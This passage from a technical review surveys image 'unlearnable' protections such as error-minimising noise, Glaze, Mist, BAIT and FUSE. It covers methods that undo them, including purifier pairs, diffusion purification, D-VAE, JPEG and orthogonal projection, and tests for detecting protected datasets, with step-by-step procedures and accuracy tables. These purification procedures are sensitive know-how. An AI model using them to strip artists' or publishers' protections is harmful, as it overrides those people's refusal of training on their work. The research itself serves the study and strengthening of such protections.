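Some protections need more pairs than others. With 500 pairs, purification restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to above 93% for seven of the nine protections. Accuracy reached only 84.34% for REM, a version of error-minimising noise hardened against adversarial training, and 86.81% for the error-maximising noise of Fowl and colleagues. 1,000 pairs were enough to overcome REM. For error-maximising noise, accuracy was still 88.60% with 2,000 pairs and rose to 92.91% with 4,000. A purifier that used 10,000 clean images and no pairs reached 91.60% against the same noise, so pairs are not always the trainer's best option.

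Pairs from another dataset can fail badly. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after purification by a bridge trained on 4,000 pairs, first from CIFAR-10 itself and then from CIFAR-100:

| Protection | Pairs from CIFAR-10 | Pairs from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel (OPS) | 93.50 | 93.43 |
| Artificial patterns (LSP) | 93.93 | 90.26 |
| Error-maximising noise | 92.91 | 78.18 |
| Error-minimising noise | 93.87 | 63.90 |
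| Autoregressive noise | 93.56 | 32.16 |
| Game-theoretic noise (GUE) | 93.84 | 27.65 |

In the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, no method got above 58.18%. Pairs made with one protection also did little against most others on CIFAR-10, so the trainer has to know which method the publisher used.

Wang and colleagues suggest that OPS and LSP transfer well because their patterns are regular. Pairs from Monet's paintings worked for Voloshin's, while pairs from CIFAR-100 mostly failed for CIFAR-10, probably because most of the methods in the table compute new noise for each dataset. The CIFAR-100 pairs therefore show a different perturbation as well as different pictures. Glaze, Mist, Fawkes and LowKey each apply the same procedure to everyone's pictures, and pairs from strangers' pictures worked against all four. If so, poor transfer protects a publisher who makes its own noise much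 more than someone who downloads a public tool.

Sample-wise error-minimising noise also complicates the averages above, because it depends on the whole set of images that the publisher optimises together. A trainer who ran the same code on 500 leaked images would get different noise, and the resulting pairs might be misleading. Wang and colleagues avoided this by generating noise for the protected and reference images together, then taking pairs from the reference images. They acknowledge that this gives the trainer slightly more than their scenario allows.

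In a stricter test of three methods, the publisher made the noise from its 40,000 images alone and then applied the finished method to the extra ones. With 500 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.98% for class-wise error-minimising noise, 92.99% for OPS and 80.20% for error-maximising noise. With 4,000 pairs, all three were above 93%. Joint generation therefore isn't necessary for these methods, but the trainer in this test could still submit images to the publisher's own version of the method. That isn't possible when a company protects its catalogue with private code and offers no tool. The evidence is strongest for protections that handle any picture on request, including the tools that ordinary people use.

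### Keeping pairs away from the trainer

Wang and colleagues think the best remedy is to stop trainers from running the tool on other people's pictures. They recommend three measures to tool providers and report having notified several providers of the risk. They have not tested any of the measures.

Providers could check who owns a picture. For art, Wang and colleagues propose a register of styles. No two users could register the same style, no user could register conflicting styles, and each user could protect only work that fits their registered style. The Monet result is a serious problem for this plan, because a trainer could register as an artist, submit its own paintings, and probably get pairs that work against other artists. The rules would also be hard on honest users, since many artists share a style or change theirs. Ownership checks make more sense for protections whose pairs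 transfer poorly.

Providers could also stop offering programs that run on the user's own computer, because they can't control how people use them. For *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, the researchers asked the Glaze team for code with adjustable settings, and when the team refused, they used the public program instead. Withdrawing such programs would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. An online service could refuse suspicious requests, but limiting the number of pictures per user would not help much, because a trainer may need only five or ten paintings, fewer than an ordinary artist would want to protect. Artists would also have to upload their clean originals to the service, which could then leak them.

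The remaining proposal is to add secret settings or random seeds, so that a trainer can't reproduce the publisher's perturbation exactly. The experiments give mixed evidence on whether this could work. Poor transfer between protections on CIFAR-10 suggests that a sufficiently different perturbation would make the trainer's pairs ineffective. For paintings, however, even switching from Mist to Glaze didn't change the perturbation enough.

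Choosing protections at random fails without secrecy. Wang and colleagues tested a tool that applied one of five protections to each image at random. The mixture initially protected CIFAR-10 poorly, allowing 61.60% accuracy, and 250 pairs of clean and protected images raised this to 93.00%. The trainer's pairs included examples of all five protections, which a good secret key would prevent.

None of these measures helps if the unprotected original of a published picture leaks, because the trainer then has both versions and doesn't need the tool. An artist who replaces an unprotected file with a protected one gives both versions to anyone who saved the first file. Restricting the tool also doesn't stop purifiers that train only on public data, such as those in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026).

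Users have fewer options. Wang and colleagues advise them to release as few clean pictures as possible, and suggest they might publish decoy images designed to spoil the bridge's training. A trainer could get around the decoys by making pairs of clean and protected images from someone else's pictures, at least where a bridge trained on those pairs also works on the user's images.

### Protections designed to survive purification

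In 2025 Wang and colleagues knew of no protection that could effectively resist purification by diffusion models. Newer work reports some progress against purifiers in general. *BlurGuard* (2025), which protects pictures against AI editing, withstood seven purification methods, and purification occasionally strengthened its protection. It puts little of its perturbation into fine detail, so smoothing away fine detail doesn't remove it. A bridge, however, learns whatever change appears in its training pairs, so it isn't limited to fine detail.

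Li and colleagues designed BAIT to withstand pretrained networks. It uses a generator network to produce the noise for each image. If a publisher released that generator as a tool, a trainer could make pairs with it, as with Glaze. No published protection yet seems to have held up against a trainer with pairs made by the same tool.

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) comes closest to a general approach. It includes the purifier in the calculation of the perturbation:

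$$\delta^{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\text{Pure}(x+\delta);\theta\big)$$

The publisher looks for a perturbation within the limit $\eta$ that keeps the loss of the imitator's generator high even after the imitator has purified the picture and trained on it as well as possible. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar against their own method.

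To defend against a purifier, the publisher has to know it in advance. The publisher can test a perturbation against an ordinary diffusion purifier, which already exists, but the trainer makes a bridge from the protection tool's output, so the bridge can exist only after the tool does. If the publisher changes the tool to defeat one bridge, the trainer can run the new version on its clean images and train another. Lasting protection would have to keep the picture recognisable to people while producing pairs of clean and protected images from which no bridge could learn to undo the perturbation.

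## Recovery without access to the protection tool

A trainer who can't run the protection tool still has the protected images, perhaps some clean ones, and any freely downloadable trained network. The table lists the main ways of using these, starting with those that use the most informative clean data. Each figure is a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when the protected images carry error-minimising noise. With no countermeasure, accuracy in these experiments was between 12% and 25%.

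| Method | Clean data the trainer needs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AVATAR, a purifier built on a diffusion model | All 50,000 originals | 89.54 |
| Weight recovery | 10,000 of the originals, with labels | 78.55 |
| Feature reweighting | 5,000 of the originals, with labels | 39.56 |
| Learnable examples, another diffusion purifier | 10,000 other CIFAR-10 images, no labels | 93.1 |
| Learnable examples | Images from CIFAR-100 | 92.1 |
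| Learnable examples | Photos of house numbers | 89.3 |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained network | None, but the network has already learned from ImageNet | 61.82 |
| D-VAE, a purifier that learns from the protected images | None | 91.42 |
| Adversarial training | None | 85.64 |
| JPEG compression | None | 85.61 |
| Orthogonal projection | None | 65.17 (89.98 for class-wise noise) |
| Automatically chosen augmentation | None | 56.05 |

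The figures come from several papers with different training set-ups, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, more clean data did not always bring higher accuracy. Weight recovery and feature reweighting used clean originals and did worse than several methods that used no clean images. These two methods are more useful for testing what a network learns from protected images than as practical training methods.

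### Clean images of the same kind

A network trained on protected images may need only a tiny change to its weights to become useful. Wang and colleagues, who devised the learnability certificate, trained a ResNet-18 on images with error-minimising noise and then fine-tuned it on clean images. They limited the total change in the weights, and brought the weights back within the limit whenever an update exceeded it. With 5 to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set, or 2,500 to 5,000 images, accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. In a later test with 20% of the set, it rose from 11.89% to 78.55%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy reached only 43.01%.

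Most of this recovery took place within a distance of 1 from the starting weights, an average change of about 0.0003 per weight in ResNet-18. That is roughly a thirtieth of the usual difference between two networks trained from different random starts. In federated learning, where several parties train a shared model by sending their weights to a server, a participant could train on protected images and then repair the weights with a change small enough to pass the server's checks for unusual contributions.

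For an ordinary trainer, weight recovery is a poor use of 10,000 clean images. Huang and colleagues trained a new network on that many clean images alone, and it reached 84.30% accuracy. The clean images here were also the originals of pictures the trainer already had in protected form, so the trainer had matched pairs without needing the tool. BridgePure did far better with only 500 pairs. With 2,500 clean images, weight recovery could beat training from scratch, because a new network trained on so few would be much weaker. If it did, the repaired network must have learned something useful from the protected images.

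Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested this possibility more directly. The last layer of a classifier turns the features computed by the earlier layers into scores for each class. If those features are useful and only the last layer relies on the noise, a new last layer should be enough to recover accuracy. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on protected images for 60 passes through the data and save a copy after each pass.
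2. Freeze all the layers of each copy except the last, and train a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the training set.
3. Measure clean test accuracy and keep the best copy.

A network with random, untrained features reached 35.97% in this way, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that the network learned from the protected images. Accuracy was 69.99% for error-maximising noise, 58.73% for autoregressive noise, and 66.79% for a random pattern shared within each class. Error-minimising noise protected the images much better, with accuracy of 39.56% for the sample-wise form and 34.09% for the class-wise form, the latter slightly below the result with random features.

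The features also changed during training. They kept improving with error-maximising noise, probably because this noise contains real features of other classes. With autoregressive and random noise, the network learned useful features in the first few passes through the data and then lost them. A trainer would therefore need some clean images to know which saved version of the network to keep. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the version with the best test accuracy, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

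A network with low test accuracy may therefore still have learned something from the protected pictures. This matters to a publisher who objects to any use of its images. The practical threat is weak, because a trainer with 5,000 labelled clean images could do better by mixing them with the protected ones, as the dilution experiments showed.

### Similar images and a hidden leak

A trainer can also use clean images to learn what ordinary pictures look like. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural pictures occupy only a thin region among them, called a manifold. A protected image lies slightly outside this region. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to move it back, without needing to know how the publisher moved it out. They call the purified images "learnable examples".

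They begin by adding random noise to the protected image $x_0+\delta$ until it drowns out the perturbation:

$$\tilde{x}_{T}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T}}\,(x_0+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{T}}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the random noise, and $\bar\alpha_T$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps $T$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Because it was trained on clean images, it fills in details typical of clean images. If $T$ is too small, some of the perturbation survives, and if $T$ is too large, the model may produce a different image. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeat a short version of the process several times. At each step they steer the result towards the protected image, in its pixel values and in features that reflect how similar two images look to people. The steering works because the protected image looks almost the same as the original.

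A ResNet-18 trained on the purified images reached 90.8% to 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across five kinds of noise, compared with 95.3% for clean data. The trainer purifies the images once and can then use them for anything, including training without labels, as in SimCLR. Purification raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.9% to 86.6%, compared with 90.4% for clean images.

The diffusion model in the main experiments was trained on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, without their labels. None of these are originals of protected images, but Jiang and colleagues also used them to measure the final accuracy, so the purifier may have made the training images slightly more like the test set. Their experiments with diffusion models trained on other datasets avoid this problem. With a model trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.1% for error-minimising noise, only one point lower than in the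 main experiments. A model trained on house numbers still gave 89.3%, although the purified images were blurrier. House numbers were much less useful for purifying CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 70.9% to 52.9%.

Training on different images hurts a diffusion purifier much less than it hurt BridgePure, because a diffusion purifier learns what images look like in general and doesn't have to recognise the perturbation. Generating the noise privately therefore gives a publisher little protection against this kind of purifier.

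AVATAR, which Dolatabadi and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same procedure without the steering. Its diffusion model was trained on all 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images, the originals of the pictures it was supposed to recover. Jiang and colleagues point this out, as do Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*. This overlap is a hidden leak, because a trainer with those originals could match them to the labels on the protected copies and train on them directly. AVATAR's results therefore don't show what a trainer without the originals could achieve.

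Leaked originals probably made little difference to AVATAR's accuracy. In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on the 10,000 test images and purified without steering, which is close to AVATAR without the originals. They got 90.6% accuracy, compared with the 91.0% they list for AVATAR.

### Knowledge in a pretrained network

Many trainers download a network already trained to classify ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own images. Li and colleagues found that this alone undoes much of the protection. On CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch. Images with TUE noise, as noted earlier, are almost as useful to a pretrained network as clean ones.

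The shortcut account suggests why a pretrained network can learn from protected images. A new network has random features, and the noise is by far the easiest thing for it to learn. A pretrained network already has features that respond to fur, wings and wheels, so it can connect these to the labels about as easily as it can connect the noise. Li and colleagues checked this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones a few at a time, and accuracy fell as they replaced more. They also found that training on protected images barely changed a new network's weights but changed a pretrained network's weights about as much as training on clean images did.

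The benefit of pretraining depends on the data used for it. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, pretraining on house numbers gave 28.33% accuracy, on CIFAR-100 48.58%, and on ImageNet 61.82%. ImageNet contains many birds, dogs, ships and trucks, so the trainer is indirectly using clean pictures of the same subjects. But pretraining also helped when Li and colleagues split 200 ImageNet classes into two separate groups, one for pretraining and one for protection, with accuracy reaching 51.98% under error-minimising noise. Newer networks may be an even bigger problem, since some pretrained vision transformers scored over 90% on CIFAR-10 images with TUE noise.

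Making the noise with a pretrained network did little to help publishers when Li and colleagues tried it with three older methods. Accuracy fell from 61.82% to 59.84% for error-minimising noise and from 74.46% to 56.08% for REM, its hardened version. It hardly changed for TUE.

BAIT, their own method, makes noise strong enough to override what a picture shows. Each class has its own pattern, written $\delta^i$ for class $i$, and the publisher solves

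$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

where $x^i$ is a picture of class $i$ and $j$ is some other class. In practice the publisher alternates between two steps:

1. Train a pretrained network briefly on pictures that carry their own class's pattern and their true labels, as the trainer will do later.
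2. Put another class's pattern on each picture, for example the truck pattern on a cat, and adjust the pattern so that the network answers "truck".

The wrong classes get harder over time, from the one the network rates most plausible for the picture, to a random one, to the least plausible. If the truck pattern can make the network classify even a cat as a truck, the network has little need to rely on the truck itself when the same pattern appears on pictures of trucks.

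BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10, and that of three other pretrained networks to between 14.82% and 22.14%. It was less effective on CIFAR-100, where the four networks reached between 20.77% and 28.02%, far below the 56 to 64% they reached on clean images but well above the 1% expected by chance.

Heavy JPEG compression weakens BAIT's protection. Accuracy stayed at or below 20.41% at JPEG quality settings from 90 down to 30, but rose to 68.08% at 10, within six points of the 73.95% that clean images gave after the same compression. Li and colleagues object that compression this heavy leaves obvious flaws in the images, but someone who only wants to train an accurate model might not care. BAIT's patterns are also class-wise, and some of the methods that need no clean images are especially good at removing class-wise noise.

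### No clean images at all

Yu and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed the shortcut explanation) compared methods of this kind on CIFAR-10 with eight protections. The table gives each method's average accuracy on clean test images across the eight protections, and its accuracy when applied to clean images instead. It also includes AVATAR for comparison, although AVATAR has access to the original images.

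| Countermeasure | Protected images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.69 | 94.57 |
| Greyscale | 38.29 | 92.74 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 52.80 | 88.95 |
| Orthogonal projection with strong augmentation | 63.19 | 86.78 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 65.06 | 92.27 |
| Adversarial training | 74.68 | 85.17 |
| JPEG compression | 82.64 | 85.47 |
| AVATAR | 84.67 | 89.61 |
| D-VAE | 90.01 | 93.29 |

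JPEG compression was one of the earliest successful countermeasures and is still among those that need the least computation. It describes small blocks of a picture as a mix of smooth and finely varying patterns and then rounds the amounts, so a small perturbation can disappear in the rounding. It also removes real detail, which limits accuracy to about 85% even on clean pictures. Converting pictures to greyscale removes perturbations that rely on colour, but is much less dependable. Against error-minimising noise, it gave 93.0% accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but only 19.50% in Yu and colleagues'. The two groups may have used different versions of the noise, and a trainer wouldn't know which one a publisher had used.

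In adversarial training, a trainer who may change each pixel value by 8/255 can cancel a perturbation of that size, so the network has to learn more robust features. This takes much more computation than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training reached an average accuracy of 74.68% across eight protections, but it failed completely against OPS, which alters a single pixel by far more than 8/255. Accuracy was only 9.48% against OPS and averaged about 84% against the other seven.

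How well adversarial training works against REM depends heavily on the training settings. REM was designed to resist adversarial training, which reached only 49.2% accuracy against it in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same method with some settings changed and reached 87.07%, about the same as for clean images.

Augmentation makes random changes to training images, such as cropping them or altering their colours. Simple augmentation does little against error-minimising noise, but stronger forms do more. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, raised accuracy from 21.2% to 51.5%, and an automatically chosen set of changes raised it to 56.3%. Adversarial augmentation picks the changes that raise the loss most.

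Orthogonal projection uses linear separability against the publisher. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues first train a linear classifier on the protected images. If one pattern identifies each class, the classifier's weights come to look like those patterns. They then remove from every image whatever lies in the direction of the weights:

$$W=QR,\qquad X_r=(I-QQ^{\top})X$$

$W$ holds the weights, one column per class. The first equation turns the columns into a set of perpendicular directions $Q$, and the second subtracts from the images $X$ their components along those directions. For CIFAR-10, this removes 10 dimensions out of 3,072. On a clean dataset, it lowers accuracy only from 94.37% to 90.16%.

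Against class-wise error-minimising noise, the method raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98%. Accuracy reached 87.94% against OPS, where adversarial training had failed. It was much lower against noise that varies from image to image, at 65.17% for sample-wise error-minimising noise, 14.74% for error-maximising noise and 13.03% for autoregressive noise. Provable separability therefore has a drawback for publishers as well as a benefit. Zhu, Yu and Gao's theorem guarantees that a linear classifier can find the shared patterns, and a trainer who finds them can subtract them.

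D-VAE, the method of Yu and colleagues, covers more kinds of noise. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a short code and another that rebuilds the image from it. Training can limit how much information the code carries, by penalising codes whose distribution strays from a standard bell curve. Yu and colleagues found that a tight limit removes perturbations more readily than real content, and proved a result for a simplified case with two classes that suggests why. Let $r$ be half the distance between the two class averages of a feature, divided by the feature's spread within a class. The feature's divergence from a standard bell curve, $S(r)$, then satisfies

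$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\;\le\; S(r)\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$$

and grows with $r$. A feature with $r=1$ has a divergence of at most 0.35, and one with $r=10$ has at least 1.6, so the limit distorts the latter more. Good shortcuts have a high $r$, because they differ clearly between classes and vary little within one. A publisher could lower $r$ to get past the autoencoder, but the noise would then be a weaker shortcut.

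D-VAE adds a second decoder, which tries to reproduce whatever the first one leaves out. It receives the code and a vector learned for each class, so it tends to pick up patterns that go with the label. The trainer uses it in two rounds:

1. Train D-VAE on the protected images with a tight limit, so that most of the perturbation ends up in the second decoder. Subtract that decoder's output from the images.
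2. Train it again on the results with a looser limit and subtract once more. Then pass the images through the network and keep the first decoder's reconstructions.

To check that D-VAE had isolated the real shortcut, Yu and colleagues added the extracted noise to clean images and trained a new network on them. For error-minimising noise, this network classified 91.3% of the original protected images correctly but only 9.6% of clean test images. The second decoder did not separate error-maximising noise as well, but accuracy after the full procedure was still 90.48%. Accuracy was lowest for REM, at 86.38%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, average accuracy over four protections rose from 4.67% to 75.00%.

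Against the protections available in 2024, a trainer could recover most of the accuracy using only the publisher's protected images, without any clean images, the protection tool or a pretrained network.

### Newer protections

Making noise that survives augmentation and defensive training has since become a research direction, according to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026). In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) focus on augmentation. They used DeepAA, which automatically searches for a good sequence of image changes. It raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet on error-minimising noise from 21.38% to 66.14%, and that of a ResNet-18 on protected faces from 1.49% to 48.75%. They call this threat newly discovered, although Jiang and colleagues had reported a similar effect two years earlier.

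ARMOR accounts for augmentation when it generates the noise. The publisher can't know which augmentations the trainer will use, so ARMOR chooses a set for each class that keeps the distribution of augmented pictures as close as possible to that of the originals. It then optimises the noise on the augmented pictures. The source model has an extra module that relates distant parts of a picture to each other, which is meant to help it benefit from augmentation as much as a stronger network would. Gong and colleagues report that accuracy under augmentation was up to 60% lower than with older protections, and that ARMOR also resists adversarial training. Purifiers such as D-VAE pose a different threat from augmentation because they try to remove the noise.

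FUSE, by Cai and colleagues, is designed for a trainer who filters the images. A low-pass filter keeps an image's slowly varying patterns, which give the broad shapes, and removes the rapidly varying ones, which give the fine texture. Cai and colleagues found that such a filter raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.54% to 54.16% for LSP noise and from 10.03% to 52.16% for TUE, so much of the protection must have been in the fine texture.

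They train a generator network to make noise that works at every level of detail. At each training step they remove a random band of frequencies from the protected image and require the rest to remain a shortcut. They also reward noise whose energy is spread widely:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{T}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)-\mathcal{H}(\delta)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ removes the random band, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the noise's energy, which is higher when the energy is spread over more frequencies. Further terms encourage the same prediction from the coarse and fine parts of a protected picture. Accuracy after low-pass filtering was 10.13% with the full method and 57.35% without the random removal and the entropy reward.

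FUSE also held up well against the older countermeasures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.80% with adversarial training, 12.23% with D-VAE and 10.50% with orthogonal projection. These results are hard to explain, because Cai and colleagues describe FUSE as a class-wise method, and orthogonal projection and D-VAE both look for patterns that go with a class. Adversarial training at the usual strength could also cancel noise limited to 8/255. FUSE may really resist all three, but the history of REM suggests that another group should repeat the tests with other training settings. A diffusion purifier trained on similar pictures would be a harder test, since it doesn't depend on finding a pattern for each class.

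Cai and colleagues' own results include partial breaks of the protection. JPEG compression at quality 10, combined with a low-pass filter, raised accuracy to 54.56%, compared with 82.24% for clean images after the same treatment. At quality 20, accuracy was only 35.16%, so the trainer has to compress the images very heavily.

The other break came from CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions. Without any further training, CLIP labels 79.21% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned its last layers on clean images, which raised this to 90.52%, and on FUSE images, which raised it to 86.24%. FUSE protected the pictures better than the older error-minimising noise in this test, but the trainer still got about 62% of the gain that clean images gave, compared with 97% for the older noise. No perturbation could have reduced the 79.21% accuracy that CLIP had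 before fine-tuning on any of the publisher's images.

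## Tests of whether protected images can be detected

A trainer who tries to undo the protection usually knows or suspects that the images are protected, but someone who has just scraped a million pictures may not, because protected images look normal. This trainer would benefit from knowing whether a whole dataset is protected, since a model trained on it would be unreliable. Knowing which images in a mixture are protected would help even more, because most scraped collections will contain both protected and clean images. Researchers have tested methods for both tasks, and sorting a mixture is much harder.

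### Why ordinary validation misses the protection

Trainers normally hold back part of a dataset, called the validation set, and use it to check the finished model. If the whole dataset is protected, a model that does badly on clean images can still pass this check, because the held-back images carry the same noise as the rest. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of noise. The networks classified at least 99.98% of the held-back protected images correctly, but only 10 to 15% of clean ones.

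A score that high is suspicious on CIFAR-10, where a good network reaches about 95%. But a trainer with a new dataset doesn't know what score to expect.

A trainer can detect the problem by testing the network on a few trusted clean images. Suppose the trainer takes 20 photos of cats, trucks and so on with a phone and labels them by hand. A network with 10% accuracy would get about two of them right, and would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of getting ten or more right. A properly trained network should get most of them right, even if the photos differ somewhat from its training images.

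Protection can also be detected during training by tracking the model's accuracy on clean test images. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) cites earlier findings that, when the training images are protected, this accuracy tends to reach a high peak and then end much lower. With clean training data, it rises along with training accuracy. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's tests with autoregressive noise, a ResNet-18 peaked at 65.70% and finished at 17.18%. The peak is the best result from four learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters.

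A trainer without any clean images can't see this peak, but can check training accuracy at a low learning rate instead. At a rate too low for a network to learn clean CIFAR-10 images well, networks still reached 100% training accuracy on protected ones.

These signs are weaker if only part of the dataset is protected. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, point out that a model trained on a mixture of protected and clean images performs reasonably well, so the trainer may not notice anything wrong. In the dilution experiments, accuracy was about 87% when four-fifths of the images were protected.

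### Testing a whole dataset

Zhu, Yu and Gao propose two tests that need no clean images. The first, Simple Networks Detection, relies on their finding that a very simple network can fit many protected datasets but not ordinary photographs:

1. Take a linear classifier, or a network with two layers whose hidden layer has as many units as an image has values (3,072 for CIFAR-10).
2. Train it on the whole dataset.
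3. Measure its accuracy on the same images. If this is above 70%, report the dataset as protected.

Their second test shifts the brightness of the images:

1. Split the dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Add 0.5 to every value in the training images, on a scale from 0 to 1, or subtract 0.5 from every value.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images.
4. Test it on the validation images, which keep their original brightness. If accuracy is above 70%, report the dataset as protected.

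A shift of 0.5 is about 16 times the usual noise limit. A network trained on very bright or very dark photos has trouble recognising normal ones, so a clean dataset gives low accuracy. In a protected dataset, the noise remains recognisable after the shift, so a network that relies on it still does well.

The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Anything above 70 counts as protected.

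| Images | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Darkened by 0.5 | Brightened by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 | 42.12 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 97.85 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximising noise | 80.48 | 98.52 | 99.96 | 99.20 |
| Autoregressive noise | 46.96 | 96.75 | 90.96 | 99.98 |
| One altered pixel (OPS) | 99.94 | 99.78 | 98.66 | 85.13 |
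| A different blur for each class (CUDA) | 97.89 | 80.40 | 13.62 | 25.08 |
| Noise against training without labels (CP) | 47.49 | 56.87 | 81.31 | 78.28 |

Zhu, Yu and Gao say that their methods can identify all existing unlearnable examples, but no single test caught all 18 protected versions of CIFAR-10. The two-layer network missed CP, both brightness tests missed CUDA, and the linear classifier missed three versions. A trainer who used the two-layer network and a brightness test together would have caught all 18.

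Of 30 protected datasets, including some made from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the linear classifier missed six and the two-layer network missed one. None of the tests raised a false alarm at the 70% threshold, but only three clean datasets were tested. False alarms are likely when clean images are easy to classify. For example, a linear classifier correctly labels over 90% of the clean handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard benchmark, so Simple Networks Detection would flag that dataset as protected.

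Small datasets cause the same problem. A linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, if the number of images is no larger than the number of values in each image. A dataset of CIFAR-sized pictures therefore needs well over 3,000 images. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so in principle the classifier could fit 100,000 such photos whether or not they were protected. The trainer could shrink the photos first, but this might also remove some of the noise. Simple Networks Detection is therefore no use for checking 20 paintings by one artist.

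The trainer also has to be careful with augmentation, because even the usual random cropping and flipping can defeat the linear test. Under stronger augmentation, including random colour changes, the two-layer network fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images and about 27% of those with error-minimising noise, so the test couldn't distinguish them. This doesn't help the publisher much, since the trainer can switch augmentation off for the test. The finding also led Zhu, Yu and Gao to a countermeasure that combines strong augmentation with noise designed to confuse a two-layer network. It raised accuracy on sample-wise error-minimising images from 10.09% to 88.01%, and training took about 80 minutes, compared with 270 for adversarial training.

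Both tests classify the dataset as a whole, and they become unreliable when many of the images are clean. Zhu, Yu and Gao tried the darkening test on partly protected versions of CIFAR-10 with five kinds of noise. It detected all five when 60% of the images were protected, two when 40% were, and one when 20% were. In a collection scraped from the whole web, the protected share would probably be far below 20%.

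### Finding protected images by how fast a network learns them

Yu, Zheng and colleagues separate protected images from clean ones by relying on how quickly networks learn shortcuts. They trained a network on half of an evenly mixed dataset and tested it on the other half. For error-minimising noise and OPS, accuracy on the unseen protected images approached 100% after a few passes through the data, while accuracy on the clean images rose slowly. An image that the network gets wrong early in training is therefore probably clean.

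The gap shrinks as the network learns from the clean images too. Their method, iterative filtering, keeps the gap wide by moving suspected clean images into new classes. A picture of a cat that the network gets wrong receives the label "clean cat", so CIFAR-10 ends up with 20 classes instead of ten. The network then learns to put other clean cats in the new class, while protected cats stay in the old one. The procedure is as follows:

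1. Split the mixture at random into two halves.
2. Train a new network on one half and stop early.
3. Test it on the other half. Move every image that still has its original label, and that the network gets wrong, to the matching "clean" class.
4. Repeat with a new split until a round moves no more than 2% of the dataset.
5. Train a network on the images that still have their original labels, and test it on those in the "clean" classes. Return any that it recognises to their original class, because early rounds will have moved some protected images by mistake.
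6. Filter again until few images move. Report the images that still have their original labels as protected.

The table gives the results, in per cent, for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10. Yu, Zheng and colleagues define their two error rates as shares of the clean images and of the protected images, but the rates are consistent with their accuracy figures only if read as shares of the flagged images and of the unflagged images. The table uses this second reading, and the last column follows from it.

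| Share protected | Images sorted correctly | Flagged images that were clean | Unflagged images that were protected | Protected images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.3 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 18 |
| 40% | 88.9 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 72 |
| 60% | 95.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 97 |
| 80% | 98.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 99.8 |

The 83.3% accuracy in the first row is only slightly better than the 80% that calling every image clean would score. With 20% of the images protected, the method missed more than four-fifths of the protected ones. Each training half probably had too few of them for the method to learn the noise before it started moving images.

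By the same calculation, the method found more than 90% of the images with OPS, LSP or REM noise when at least 60% of the mixture was protected. It failed on autoregressive noise. With 60% protected, it found about 2% of those images, and with 80% protected, it flagged nearly every image, including about four-fifths of the clean ones.

Detection worked better on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet with only 20% of the images protected, iterative filtering found about 94% of the images protected with error-minimising noise, although nearly a quarter of the images it flagged were clean. Detectors designed for backdoors did much worse. One of them, TeCo, classified about half the CIFAR-10 images correctly, no better than chance.

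### Finding protected images by extracting the noise

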